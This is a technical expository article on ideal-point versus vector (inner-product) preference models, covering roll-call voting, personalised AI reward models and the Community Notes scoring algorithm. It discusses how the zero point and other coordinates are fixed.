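$$\underbrace{2\langle a_i,e_1-e_2\rangle}_{\text{a vector model}}\;-\;\underbrace{\left(\lVert e_1\rVert^2-\lVert e_2\rVert^2\right)}_{\text{the same for all users}}.$$

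An ideal-point model is therefore a vector model with $v_i=2a_i$ that also subtracts each response's squared distance from the origin. Subtracting this term makes liking peak. It also explains the example above. If we measure lengths from 200 words, answers of 150 and 250 words are equally far from the origin, so the subtracted terms cancel when we compare the two answers.

Comparisons cannot separate the two accounts if the model also has a free term $b(e)$ for each response, which can take whatever value fits. Any vector model with such a term can be rewritten as

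$$\langle v_i,e\rangle+b(e)=-\left\lVert e-\tfrac12v_i\right\rVert^2+\left(b(e)+\lVert e\rVert^2\right)+\tfrac14\lVert v_i\rVert^2,$$

which is an ideal-point model with a different free term, plus a constant for the user that cancels. The roll-call model has a free term of this kind, $\alpha_j$, for each bill, so the same ambiguity affects legislators' ideal points.

The accounts also coincide when every embedding has length one, which many embedding models ensure by rescaling. Then $\lVert e\rVert^2$ is 1 for every response and cancels, so the response nearest to the ideal point is also the one farthest in its direction. But this requires ordinary Euclidean distance. With a learned matrix $M$, the term becomes $e^\top Me$, which can vary even among embeddings of length one. If $M$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the term is 4 for a response at (1, 0) and 1 for a response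 at (0, 1).

A vector model can produce a peak in length if, for example, its network computes both $\ell$ and $\ell^2$ as features. The score $6\ell-\ell^2$ is an inner product of these features with the weights 6 and −1, and it is highest at $\ell=3$. An inner product rules out a peak only in the features that the network computes, so whether it rules out a peak in length depends on how those features change as answers get longer.

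### The same dispute over voters

Brady's *Traits versus Issues* (1990) used the two models to study whether Americans vote for persons or for policies. Nearly everyone wants more competence in a candidate, but people disagree about how liberal a candidate should be. Factor analysis is a vector model because it assumes straight-line effects, so it suits traits such as competence, while an ideal-point model suits issues. Brady fitted both to data from the 1980 National Election Study, in which 1,015 respondents rated eight politicians and the two parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The table gives the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better.

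| Dimensions | Factor analysis | Ideal points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 483 | 331 |
| 2 | 313 | 187 |
| 3 | 188 | 139 |
| 4 | 143 | 137 |

With the same number of dimensions, the ideal-point model has only one more parameter and always does better. Brady concluded that voters judge candidates mainly by issues rather than traits. He acknowledged that a strict test of fit rejects every model in the table.

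Most of the advantage disappears if factor analysis gets one more dimension, as the figures of 139 and 143 show. This is because, as Brady proved, when an analyst uses only the averages and covariances of the ratings, an ideal-point model in $T$ dimensions is a factor model in $T+1$ dimensions whose extra factor must affect all candidates equally.

This extra factor comes from the term $\lVert a_i\rVert^2$. People far from the centre are far from most candidates, so they give lower ratings overall. But some people may rate everyone warmly and others rate everyone coolly, whatever their politics. That habit would also add a factor that affects all candidates equally, so Brady's result favours ideal points only if the habit isn't the cause. This test doesn't work for reward models trained on comparisons, because $\lVert a_i\rVert^2$ cancels when two options are compared.

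The political scientists George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald turned direction into a full theory of voting in 1989. They measured the positions of voters and candidates from a neutral point and multiplied the two to get the voter's utility. Suppose a voter is at 1, slightly to the right, and the candidates are at 1 and 4. The proximity model predicts a vote for the candidate at 1, who agrees with the voter exactly. The directional model gives the candidates utilities of 1 and 4, so it predicts a vote for the more extreme one. To avoid predicting that the most extreme candidate always wins, Rabinowitz and Macdonald added a penalty for candidates outside a "region of acceptability". A developer who caps the length of answers under a vector reward makes a similar correction.

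Many researchers then compared the two theories on election surveys and reached opposite conclusions. Jeffrey Lewis and Gary King argued in 1999 that the surveys contained no evidence either way, because the results depended on statistical assumptions that nobody could test with the existing data. One such assumption was whether to measure a candidate's position by each voter's own placement or by the average placement of all voters. Voters may place a candidate they like closer to themselves than the candidate really is, which would make nearness look more important. But if voters really perceive candidates differently, the average misstates the position each voter was responding to.

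Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling avoided this problem in 2008 with a survey experiment on health policy. They told a nationally representative sample of Americans where hypothetical candidates stood, and chose the positions so that the theories predicted different votes. They also tested a third theory, discounting, in which voters expect politicians to deliver only part of what they promise. A discounting voter may choose a candidate whose position is more extreme than their own because they expect the resulting policy to be close to what they want. Proximity voting was about twice as common as discounting and four times as common as directional voting.

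The experiment's results are good evidence that many people have a best position on a policy, but they don't settle whether people judge AI responses the same way. People may prefer a certain length of answer and still want as much accuracy as they can get. The experiment's design applies more readily to AI responses. To tell the two theories apart, a researcher needs two options on the same side of the neutral point, one close to the person's own position and the other well beyond it.

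### Recent reward models use direction

Most recent personalised reward models use an inner product. PAL's recommended version, PAL-B, is one of them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small set of basis rewards $R_1,\dots,R_B$ that all users share, and score a response for user $i$ by

$$s_i(e)=\sum_{k=1}^{B}w_{ik}R_k(e),$$

where the user's weights are non-negative and sum to one. They show that PAL-B is a special case of this formula. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same formula in their method PReF but let the weights take any sign. So do Barreto and colleagues, whose reward features play the part of the basis rewards. With signed weights, one feature for length can serve both users who like long answers and users who like short ones. With LoRe's non-negative weights, these users need two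 basis rewards that pull in opposite directions.

These basis rewards can have peaks. Suppose LoRe learned the two basis rewards $-(\ell-1)^2$ and $-(\ell-9)^2$, which peak at 100 and 900 words. A user who weights them equally has the total reward $-(\ell-5)^2-16$, which peaks at 500 words. In general, the peak lies at the weighted average of the two lengths, just as a PAL-A user lies at a weighted average of prototypes. But Bose and colleagues computed each basis reward in their experiments as a linear function of a fixed embedding, so a reward can peak at some length only if the embedding varies nonlinearly with length.

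*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, by Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), reintroduces distance, but uses it to weight the basis rewards for each user. The method represents each user and each basis reward by a normal distribution in a common space. The closer a basis reward's distribution is to the user's, the more weight it gets. The method then scores responses with the same weighted sum as LoRe, so a response's score does not depend on its distance from the user.

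| Method | How it scores a response | What represents a user |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A | Minus squared distance | Ideal point |
| PAL-B | Inner product | Direction that depends on the prompt |
| LoRe | Weighted sum | Non-negative weights |
| PReF and reward features | Weighted sum | Weights of any sign |
| Lee and colleagues | Weighted sum | Non-negative weights, set by distance |

Barreto and colleagues give practical reasons for choosing a weighted sum. With the features fixed, fitting a new user's weights is logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima. Developers can add hand-made features, for example for safety, and existing methods can steer a language model towards any weighted sum of rewards without retraining it. The first reason applies equally to ideal points, because the identity above shows that when the positions of the responses are fixed, the log odds are linear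 in the ideal point, so fitting it is also logistic regression. None of these reasons is about whether people's liking has a peak.

LoRe and PReF each predicted choices better than PAL in experiments run by their own developers. The accuracies Bose and colleagues report are for users outside the training data.

| Data | One reward for all | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
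| Reddit summaries | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

These results provide little evidence about whether liking depends on nearness or direction. The PersonalLLM users are simulated, and their scores are weighted sums of ten existing reward models, exactly the form LoRe uses. The Reddit and PRISM choices came from real people, but PAL trained a neural network on the embeddings while LoRe trained only a linear map. New PRISM users supplied fewer than four comparisons on average, so the difference there may be due to the number of parameters rather than to nearness or direction.

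Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with PAL on simulated users who each had two traits, such as liking verbose answers or liking concise ones. After ten answers from each new user, PReF scored 83 per cent and PAL 59 per cent. Such a trait specifies a direction but no ideal length, although the language model that simulated the users may have treated some answers as too long.

Simulated users of this sort also hide the danger of optimising too far. Barreto and colleagues used their personalised reward to choose the best of up to 40 responses, and its lead over an ordinary reward grew with the number of candidates. But every simulated user either liked or disliked length, so none had a preferred length that an answer could exceed.

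Shenfeld and colleagues tested optimised answers on 28 volunteers. They learned each volunteer's preferences from 15 comparisons, then asked the volunteer to choose between ordinary GPT-4o answers and personalised versions. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57 to 77). A reward based on direction can therefore help when a system optimises for it only to a limited extent. The study did not include an ideal-point reward or vary the strength of the optimisation, so it does not show where the benefit would end.

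PReF's way of questioning new users also makes a peak hard to detect. To learn as much as possible from each answer, the method tries to generate two responses with exactly opposite features, $\nu/2$ and $-\nu/2$. Because these responses are equally far from the origin, the only term that distinguishes an ideal-point model in that feature space from a vector model is zero. The questions are efficient if the vector model is right, but if it is wrong, no one could tell from the answers.

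### A direct test on 11 deliberation datasets

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compares distance and inner product while keeping almost everything else the same. The data come from surveys and online platforms where people write their own opinions and then rate or vote on other statements. The 11 datasets cover subjects such as abortion, campus protests and the minimum wage, and include 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Blair and colleagues compute each participant's position from the participant's own text instead of fitting it to their choices. Each test item contains that text and two statements, one of which the participant liked more than the other. A scorer is right if it gives the preferred statement the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

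Ordinary embeddings do poorly at this because they reflect wording and topic as well as opinion. To show this, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once keeping most of the wording but reversing the opinion. This gave 875 hard cases. For example, one participant thought that something "should be legal" and that religion has no place in politics, and the reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". In embeddings from sentence-T5-XL, this reversal was more similar to the original (0.87) than a faithful paraphrase was (0.82).

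Sentence-T5-XL was right on 65.2 per cent of participants' real choices and 48.3 per cent of the hard cases. BGE-large, another widely used encoder, fell from 59.2 to 6.3 per cent. In real data, people who agree often use similar words, so an encoder that mostly detects similar wording can appear to detect shared opinions.

For the main comparison, Blair and colleagues left the sentence-T5-XL embeddings unchanged and learned a linear map $L^\top$ from participants' votes in each dataset. The map reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. If $\psi(a)$ is the embedding of the participant's text and $\psi(x)$ that of a statement, the ideal-point score is

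$$-\lVert L^\top\psi(a)-L^\top\psi(x)\rVert^2.$$

The original embeddings all have length one, but the mapped ones don't, so distance and inner product can give different rankings. Blair and colleagues also tried replacing the linear map with a neural network and using separate maps for participants and statements.

| Scorer | Real choices | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, one linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
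| Distance, neural network | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance, separate linear maps | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product, one linear map | 77.9% | 73.3% |

On real choices, distance and inner product are tied, since the 0.3-point gap is no larger than the variation between training runs. On the hard cases, distance scores 7.8 points higher. None of the scorers had trained on hard cases, so what the distance model learned from the votes carried over better to unusual wording.

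The hard cases do not show that participants have ideal points, because they do not test for a peak. Suppose a participant is at 1 on some issue, the paraphrase is also at 1, and the reversal is at −1. The squared distances are 0 and 4, so the distance model chooses the paraphrase. The inner products are 1 and −1, so the vector model chooses it too. Because both models give the right answer, the gap must come from how well each scorer learned to place the texts.

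The other rows of the table support this reading. The scorer with separate maps for participants and statements also uses distance, but it does about as badly on the hard cases as the inner product, so using one map for both matters about as much as using distance. The neural network also uses distance and does worst of all, probably because it overfits.

Blair and colleagues suggest that the distance of a mapped statement from the origin may record its quality, which an inner product would miss. Their figures make this doubtful as an explanation of the gap. They split the distance model's score difference on each hard case into an inner-product term and a term for distance from the origin. The second term favoured the wrong statement on average in 9 of the 11 datasets. In the foreign intervention data, for example, the inner product contributed 2.17 towards the right answer and the second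 term subtracted 0.71. The second term more likely helps during training, by producing a map whose inner products follow opinion more closely. However, the averages could hide cases where the term does help with scoring, and the figures come from a single training run.

Blair and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder on 750 artificial hard cases about other issues. This raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy to 68.6 per cent on real choices and 80.0 per cent on the hard cases. Training on artificial cases in which wording and opinion agreed gave only 67.0 and 59.3 per cent, so the conflict between wording and opinion mattered most. The fine-tuned encoder compares embeddings of length one by their inner product, which ranks statements exactly as Euclidean distance would, so the two theories are the same for it. It still came within about a point of the distance model on the hard cases, although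 it had trained on similar ones. Fitting the distance model on top of the fine-tuned encoder raised its accuracy on the hard cases to 87.4 per cent but left its accuracy on real choices almost unchanged, at 78.0 per cent.

The two models could tie on real choices even if participants have ideal points, because most pairs may set a statement the participant agrees with against one they reject, and both models predict the same choice for such pairs. Two further tests would be more informative. The first would add a free term for each statement to the inner product. If that closed the gap on the hard cases, the ideal-point model's advantage would come from having such a term rather than from a peak in liking. The second would follow Tomz and Van Houweling and offer someone who mildly supports a policy a choice between a mild and an extreme statement in favor of it. The ideal-point model predicts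 that they choose the mild statement, while the vector model predicts the extreme one.

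## Separating what everyone values from where people differ

The inner-product scorer in Blair and colleagues' comparison has no term for a statement's shared quality, the part of its score that is the same for everybody. Political scientists call this valence. They added it to their models because some candidates and proposals appeal to people across the whole range of positions, and a model with only positions can fit this only by changing where it places those candidates and proposals.

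### Valence in elections and legislatures

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, Stokes (1963) argued that theories like Downs's, in which parties compete by moving along a left–right line, fit the evidence about voters and leaders very poorly, partly because many issues have no line to move along. He called issues on which voters disagree and a party can choose a side, such as prohibition, position issues. Corruption was an example of what he called a valence issue, since nobody favours it and parties can compete only over which of them seems more honest. Magyar, Wagner and Zur, in *Party strategies*, also count competence and party unity as valence.

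John Londregan applied the idea to legislators in *Estimating Preferences from Voting Records* (Londregan, 2000). He notes that Chilean candidates on both sides supported prosperity, good schools and a clean environment. Special interests likewise describe their projects as great gains in efficiency. Such statements reveal little about anyone's ideal point, whereas a roll call forces each legislator to vote yes, vote no or abstain.

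But roll calls do not separate quality from position either. Suppose everyone thinks that the yea policy is better made than the nay policy, by an amount $v_j$. In the quadratic model, the difference in utility becomes

$$2(\zeta_j-\psi_j)\,x_i-(\zeta_j^2-\psi_j^2)+v_j.$$

A bill at 1 gives $2x_i-1$ when the existing law is at 0 and of equal quality. A bill at 1.5 gives the same expression when the law is at 0.5 and the bill has a quality advantage of 1. We therefore cannot tell from the votes whether a bill is an ordinary one or a more right-wing one that everybody considers better made. The chamber divides at 0.5 in both cases, although the midpoint of the two policies is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

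Londregan (1999) argues in *Estimating Legislators' Preferred Points* that models such as NOMINATE are not identified when they estimate the positions of legislators and proposals together, because votes are too coarse to recover continuous positions. He proposes modeling the agenda as well. For example, an analyst who assumes that a bill's position depends on its sponsor's can attribute the rest of the bill's appeal to quality, though this separation is reliable only if the assumption about sponsors is right.

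### How Community Notes scores a note

X's Community Notes uses a shared quality term to make decisions that millions of people see. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that chooses which notes to display. It codes a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

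$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general mean and $i_u$ measures how lenient the rater is. The rater and the note have positions $f_u$ and $f_n$ on one line, so their product raises the prediction when they are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term $i_n$ is the appeal that the other terms don't account for. This is a vector model with a shared quality term. In the 2022 version, a note was labeled "currently rated helpful" if $i_n$ was at least 0.40 and "currently rated not helpful" if it was at most −0.08. Notes in between needed more ratings.

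The algorithm has no data on the raters' politics. It finds all the terms by minimising the squared prediction errors plus penalties on large values. The penalty weight is 0.15 for $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ and 0.03 for the positions. Because of this fivefold difference, positions account for as much of the ratings as possible, and a note gets a high $i_n$ only if raters with different positions find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues chose these weights because they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one. They used a single dimension because a second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073.

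The core of the algorithm has changed little. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reproduces it with the same formula, the same 0.15 penalty and one dimension. According to X's documentation (2025), an additional model can delay a note for up to three hours, but the fitted factorisation determines the final status in all cases. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the ratings with two dimensions and finds that published and rejected notes still differ mainly in the note term.

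### Who counts as the neutral rater

The ratings do not determine the note term. If we add a constant $c$ to every rater's position and subtract $cf_n$ from every note's term, the prediction stays the same:

$$(i_n-cf_n)+(f_u+c)f_n=i_n+f_uf_n.$$

The table shows three notes before and after a shift of 0.5.

| Note | Position | Original note term | Note term with $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
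| B | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

With a threshold of 0.40, X would display notes A and C under the original coordinates but notes B and C under the new ones, even though both versions predict every rating equally well. For example, a rater at 1 moves to 1.5, but the last two terms of the prediction for note A still sum to 0.9.

The note term is what the model predicts for a rater at position zero, apart from the general mean and that rater's leniency. Adding 0.5 to every rater's position puts the rater who was at −0.5 at zero instead. Calling the note term "quality" therefore treats the opinion of whoever is at zero as neutral.

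Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that for any two notes with different positions, some choice of the scale's zero point reverses their quality ranking. No method that uses ratings alone can therefore recover the true order of quality in every case. The model's other free choices of coordinates don't affect the ranking.

If we place the zero point among the actual raters, the choice can change which of two notes has the higher term only when those raters disagree about which note is better. The predicted gap between two notes changes linearly with the rater's position. If raters at both ends of the line prefer one note, once leniency is set aside, so does everyone between them. That note then has the higher term wherever among them we put the zero, and only a zero beyond all the raters could reverse the order.

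In practice, the penalties make the choice. Since $c$ changes no prediction, the fit picks the value that makes the total penalty smallest. The penalty on rater positions favours putting zero at the average rater. The penalty on note terms favours whichever zero makes those terms small. Suppose that, in the original coordinates, note terms are uncorrelated with note positions and the $N$ raters have an average position of $\bar f$. If the scale stays fixed, the new zero lies at the old position

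$$\frac{\bar f}{1+5\sum_n f_n^2/N},$$

where 5 is the ratio of the two penalties. If $\bar f=0.6$ and $\sum_n f_n^2/N=0.2$, the new zero is at 0.3, halfway to the average rater. Gamba and colleagues prove the general result, in which the scale can adjust too, for noise-free ratings and very weak penalties. They also simulated 101 raters and 100 notes with some noise and equal penalties. With raters drawn around an average position of 2, the theory put the zero at 0.80, and two ways of estimating it gave 0.72 and 0.78.

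If quality is correlated with position because notes from one side really are better on average, the penalty on note terms can cause the model to attribute part of that quality to position, even when the raters are perfectly balanced. The algorithm also depends on the assumed form of preference. When Gamba and colleagues generated ratings from squared distances, it failed to recover quality even with an average rater at the true zero. This is probably because squared distance subtracts $f_n^2$ from every rater's score, which lowers the fitted note term for notes with extreme positions and makes them appear lower in quality.

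### Whether the choice can be defended

Setting zero at the average rater ranks notes by their average predicted rating, which is reasonable if the raters represent the readers. But the raters are volunteers, and the algorithm also selects among them. The 2022 version dropped raters whose early ratings matched its own provisional labels less than 66 per cent of the time. Together with a filter on note authors, this removed about half of the raters. Any such filter can move the average. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the penalty keeps new raters' positions near zero, so the algorithm treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes.

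A better defence is evidence from people other than the raters. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed random samples of Twitter users outside the programme. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this type of algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22 per cent for notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be helpful. Democrats found the new algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. Because the company used this survey to choose the algorithm, the results may overstate its benefits. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 per cent.

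These results show that the chosen notes inform people and appeal more broadly than notes chosen by a supermajority, but not that the zero point is neutral between the parties. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. That could be because the zero point is nearer to the Democrats, or because Republicans dislike notes in general.

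Gamba and colleagues suggest several ways to bring in outside information. Experts could label some notes, which would put the zero at the experts' perspective. X could also use visible signs of quality, such as whether a note cites sources. Third, X could require approval from both sides. If it required a predicted score of 0.40 from raters at both −0.5 and 0.5, only note C in the table would pass. Somebody would still have to choose the two positions, but this is easier to defend than choosing a single neutral point, because people on each side can see that their side has a veto. However, X would then reject accurate notes that one side dislikes.

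Goyal and colleagues address a different weakness. Once the algorithm has removed raters' leniency and position, it gives them all equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues multiply the note term by a sensitivity $\rho_u$ for each rater, which is larger for raters whose ratings follow the estimated quality of notes. In tests on 45 million ratings from 2024, their method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the original's accuracy on high-traffic notes. Legislators may differ in a similar way. Iaryczower and Katz (2015) find in *What Does it Take for Congress to Enact Good Policies?* that members of Congress judge bills on their merits less often when House races are uncompetitive.

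Sensitivity does not remove the ambiguity, because adding $c\rho_u$ to each rater's position and subtracting $cf_n$ from each note term leaves every prediction unchanged. The method also gives more weight to raters who agree with the current quality estimates, so if the zero point favours one side, raters on that side may gain influence.

### Training AI systems to write helpful notes

The choice of zero matters more when developers optimise for the note term. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how various types of users would rate a new note, and the system would combine these predictions into an expected note term and use it to train the AI writer. The predicted ratings do not depend on the zero, so a developer could combine them by an explicit rule, such as taking the lowest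 rating from any group, instead of using a term whose meaning depends on the penalties.

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these, the Community Writer, which they operate at SpaceXAI. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained further on what contributors had previously found helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether a draft will earn helpful status and rejects weak ones. After publication, a simpler model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail. It receives separate counts of ratings from raters with positive, neutral and negative positions, so where zero is set on the position scale affects this step too.

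In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that reached helpful status, though its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had no note from a human. Human writers remained important, since 30 per cent of these posts had no note from an AI. By September 2026, all writers together were producing 86 per cent more helpful notes per day than before the launch.

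This is strong evidence that AI writers can increase the supply of notes that pass the algorithm. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on ratings, because the Community Writer also chooses which posts to annotate and deletes its unsuccessful notes, and Miller and colleagues did not isolate that effect. They measured status, speed, views and the use of ratings, but not accuracy or political leaning. If the zero favours one side, a writer that learns to earn helpful status may learn to favour that side. Its success rate would not reveal this bias, but a new survey of readers like the one in 2022 could do so.

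X also runs Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that the system readily replaces an unhelpful version but sets a very high bar for changing a helpful one. Contributors can correct a particular note directly, but the same algorithm still determines its status.

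### The same ambiguity in a reward model

A personalised reward model has the same problem if its score consists of a common part $b(e)$ and a personal part:

$$s_i(e)=b(e)+\langle v_i,e\rangle=\bigl(b(e)-\langle c,e\rangle\bigr)+\langle v_i+c,e\rangle.$$

Adding any vector $c$ to every user's preference vector and subtracting $\langle c,e\rangle$ from the common part leaves all scores unchanged. An ideal-point score with an added quality term $q(e)$ allows the same exchange if we add $c$ to every ideal point and subtract $2\langle c,e\rangle$ from $q(e)$.

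In the earlier example with PAL's two prototypes, the log odds of picking response 1 were $4-6w_2$, where $w_2$ is the user's weight on the second prototype. The common part, 4, gives the log odds only for a user at the first prototype, and we can rewrite the formula with a different user as the reference. A developer might halve the personal part to stop the system from catering too much to individual tastes. The last column shows how this would change the log odds for a user with $w_2=0.75$, which are originally −0.5.

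| Reference user | Common part | Personal part | Log odds with the personal part halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 4 | $-6w_2$ | 1.75 |
| Halfway between | 1 | $-6(w_2-0.5)$ | 0.25 |
| Second prototype | −2 | $-6(w_2-1)$ | −1.25 |

All three versions make identical predictions until the developer changes the balance between the parts. The choice of reference then determines which response the system gives this user. The choice also matters if the developer trains a public chatbot on the common part alone, or starts new users with a personal part of zero. PAL starts new users with average weights, which makes their reference explicit, but the training users may not represent the people who later use the system.

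A penalty on large personal parts will select a reference, as it does in Community Notes, and will pull users with few comparisons towards it. The result depends on who supplied the training data and how strong the penalties are. A developer can avoid this by stating which population the common part should represent and averaging over that population. Before claiming that everyone values something, it is safer to check whether all users prefer the same response. In the example they do not, since the log odds range from 4 to −2.

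Developers can also remove the ambiguity by restricting what each part of the model may depend on. If the common part may depend only on factual accuracy and the personal part only on length, the model can't shift the effect of length from one part to the other. But the developer then needs a separate measure of accuracy and must assume in advance that users differ only about length.

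## Origin, direction and stretch: coordinates the data do not fix

The ratings in Community Notes do not determine where zero lies on the raters' line. Roll-call votes determine even less, because an analyst can shift, stretch, rotate or reflect the whole map of a legislature, adjust the roll-call parameters to match, and get the same probability for every vote. Political scientists therefore fix a few coordinates in advance. A reward model starts from known embeddings of the responses, which removes much but not all of this freedom.

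### Changes that no vote can detect

In $d$ dimensions, the quadratic voting model gives a yea the probability $\Phi(\beta_j^\top x_i-\alpha_j)$, where the ideal point $x_i$ and the coefficients $\beta_j$ are now lists of $d$ numbers. Suppose we move every legislator to

$$x_i^*=Rx_i+c,$$

where $R$ is any invertible matrix and $c$ is any list of $d$ numbers. If we also replace $\beta_j$ by $\beta_j^*=(R^{-1})^\top\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ by $\alpha_j+c^\top\beta_j^*$, the expression inside $\Phi$ keeps its value. No voting record can distinguish the two versions, as Clinton and colleagues point out.

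The table shows three such changes in one dimension. In every row, Kennedy votes yea with probability 0.001, the third senator with probability 0.5 and Helms with probability 0.84.

| Change | Kennedy | Third senator | Helms | $\beta_j$ | $\alpha_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shift by 10 | 9 | 10.5 | 11 | 2 | 21 |
| Stretch by 50 | −50 | 25 | 50 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Reflection | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

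With two or more dimensions, we can also rotate the map, or stretch one axis more than another, without changing the predicted votes. An uneven stretch changes the relative distances between legislators and policies, but each roll call determines only a dividing line and how sharply it divides the chamber. We can always find a new pair of policies that produces the stretched line.

If Bob is between Ann and Carol in one version, he is between them in every version, and if he is three times as far from Carol as from Ann, that ratio stays the same too. In a plane, however, the votes determine whether Ann is farther from Bob than Carol is from Dan only if the two pairs lie along parallel lines.

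### Anchors

The matrix $R$ contains $d^2$ free numbers and the shift $c$ contains $d$, for a total of $d(d+1)$. Douglas Rivers proved in 2003 that identifying the model requires that many independent restrictions on the ideal points. An analyst can supply them by fixing the positions of $d+1$ legislators, since each position has $d$ coordinates.

| Dimensions | Restrictions needed | Anchored legislators |
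|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |

In one dimension, Clinton and colleagues suggest placing Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1. This fixes the origin, the unit and the direction. In two dimensions, we need three legislators as anchors, and they must not lie on a straight line. If they did, we could stretch the map away from that line without moving any of them.

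Anchoring adds no information about the senators. A position of 0 means halfway between Kennedy and Helms, which is informative only to readers who already know something about the two men. Because the anchors are fixed, their positions have no margin of error, and any uncertainty about the distance between them appears as uncertainty about the other senators' positions.

In one dimension, the ideal points can also be given a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) recommend doing this after estimation rather than during it. Their program lets the positions drift while it runs, then subtracts the legislators' mean from every position and divides by their standard deviation. It uses the same mean and standard deviation to adjust the roll-call parameters, so the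 vote probabilities don't change. In a test on Supreme Court justices, the adjusted positions had converged much better after 15,000 iterations than the raw ones.

### Mirror images

Fixing the mean and the standard deviation does not fix the line's direction, because reversing the line changes neither. Half of the equally good solutions put Kennedy on the left and half put him on the right. If a Bayesian sampler spends equal time on both, everyone's average position is zero.

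This is rarely a problem in practice in one dimension. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, found that with many informative roll calls, the sampler quickly settles on one version and never reaches the other. He therefore starts it with all Democrats on the left and all Republicans on the right.

The problem is harder in two dimensions. Jackman counts eight equivalent versions of the map, since we can reverse either axis and also swap them. If the priors treat all directions alike, rotating the map through any angle also gives an equivalent version. When the votes contain little information about the second dimension, these versions overlap, and the combined estimate puts everyone near the centre. Readers could mistake this for evidence that the legislators are moderates on that dimension.

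Jackman considers priors that put Kennedy on the left and Helms on the right, but it is often unclear which legislators to use in this way on a second dimension. He prefers to anchor the axes with a few roll calls whose subject is well understood. For example, he might require that one roll call divides the chamber along the first dimension, in a stated direction, and not at all along the second. This rules out swapping the axes or reversing the first one. Another reference roll call fixes the direction of the second axis.

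Bafumi and colleagues warn that an anchor must be clearly on one side. For the Supreme Court, they suggest restricting the very liberal William Douglas's position to be negative or the very conservative Antonin Scalia's to be positive. Sandra Day O'Connor would be a poor choice, because a centrist's position could plausibly fall on either side of zero in both versions. They also suggest using the party of the president who appointed each justice and requiring that Republican appointees tend to be further right. The analyst can check the choice by plotting the posterior distribution of the restricted parameter. If the distribution piles up against zero, the restriction is cutting off part of one solution instead of separating the two.

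### What observed responses settle

These freedoms depend on two conditions: that choices depend only on how people's positions combine with the positions of the options, and that both sets of positions are unknown, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. A reward model like PAL meets the first condition but not the second, because the embeddings of the responses are known before anyone compares them. If we add 10 to every coordinate of every ideal point, the response embeddings stay fixed, so the predictions change.

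In PAL's linear case, the log odds of picking response 1 are the sum of a common part, $e_2^\top Me_2-e_1^\top Me_1$, and a personal part, $2(e_1-e_2)^\top Ma$, where $M$ defines the learned distance and $a$ is the ideal point. Canal and colleagues treat the product $Ma$ as a single unknown. The log odds are then linear in the unknowns, with coefficients known from the embeddings, so fitting the model resembles an ordinary regression. If the responses vary enough, only one $M$ and one $Ma$ give the right log odds, and when $M$ is invertible they determine $a$. The embedding space can no longer be shifted, rotated, reflected or slanted arbitrarily.

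A known link function also fixes the stretch, because doubling $M$ doubles all the log odds. But *PAL* lets the link function differ between users. If we do not know how steep a user's link function is, we cannot tell whether the user has strong preferences or chooses more consistently.

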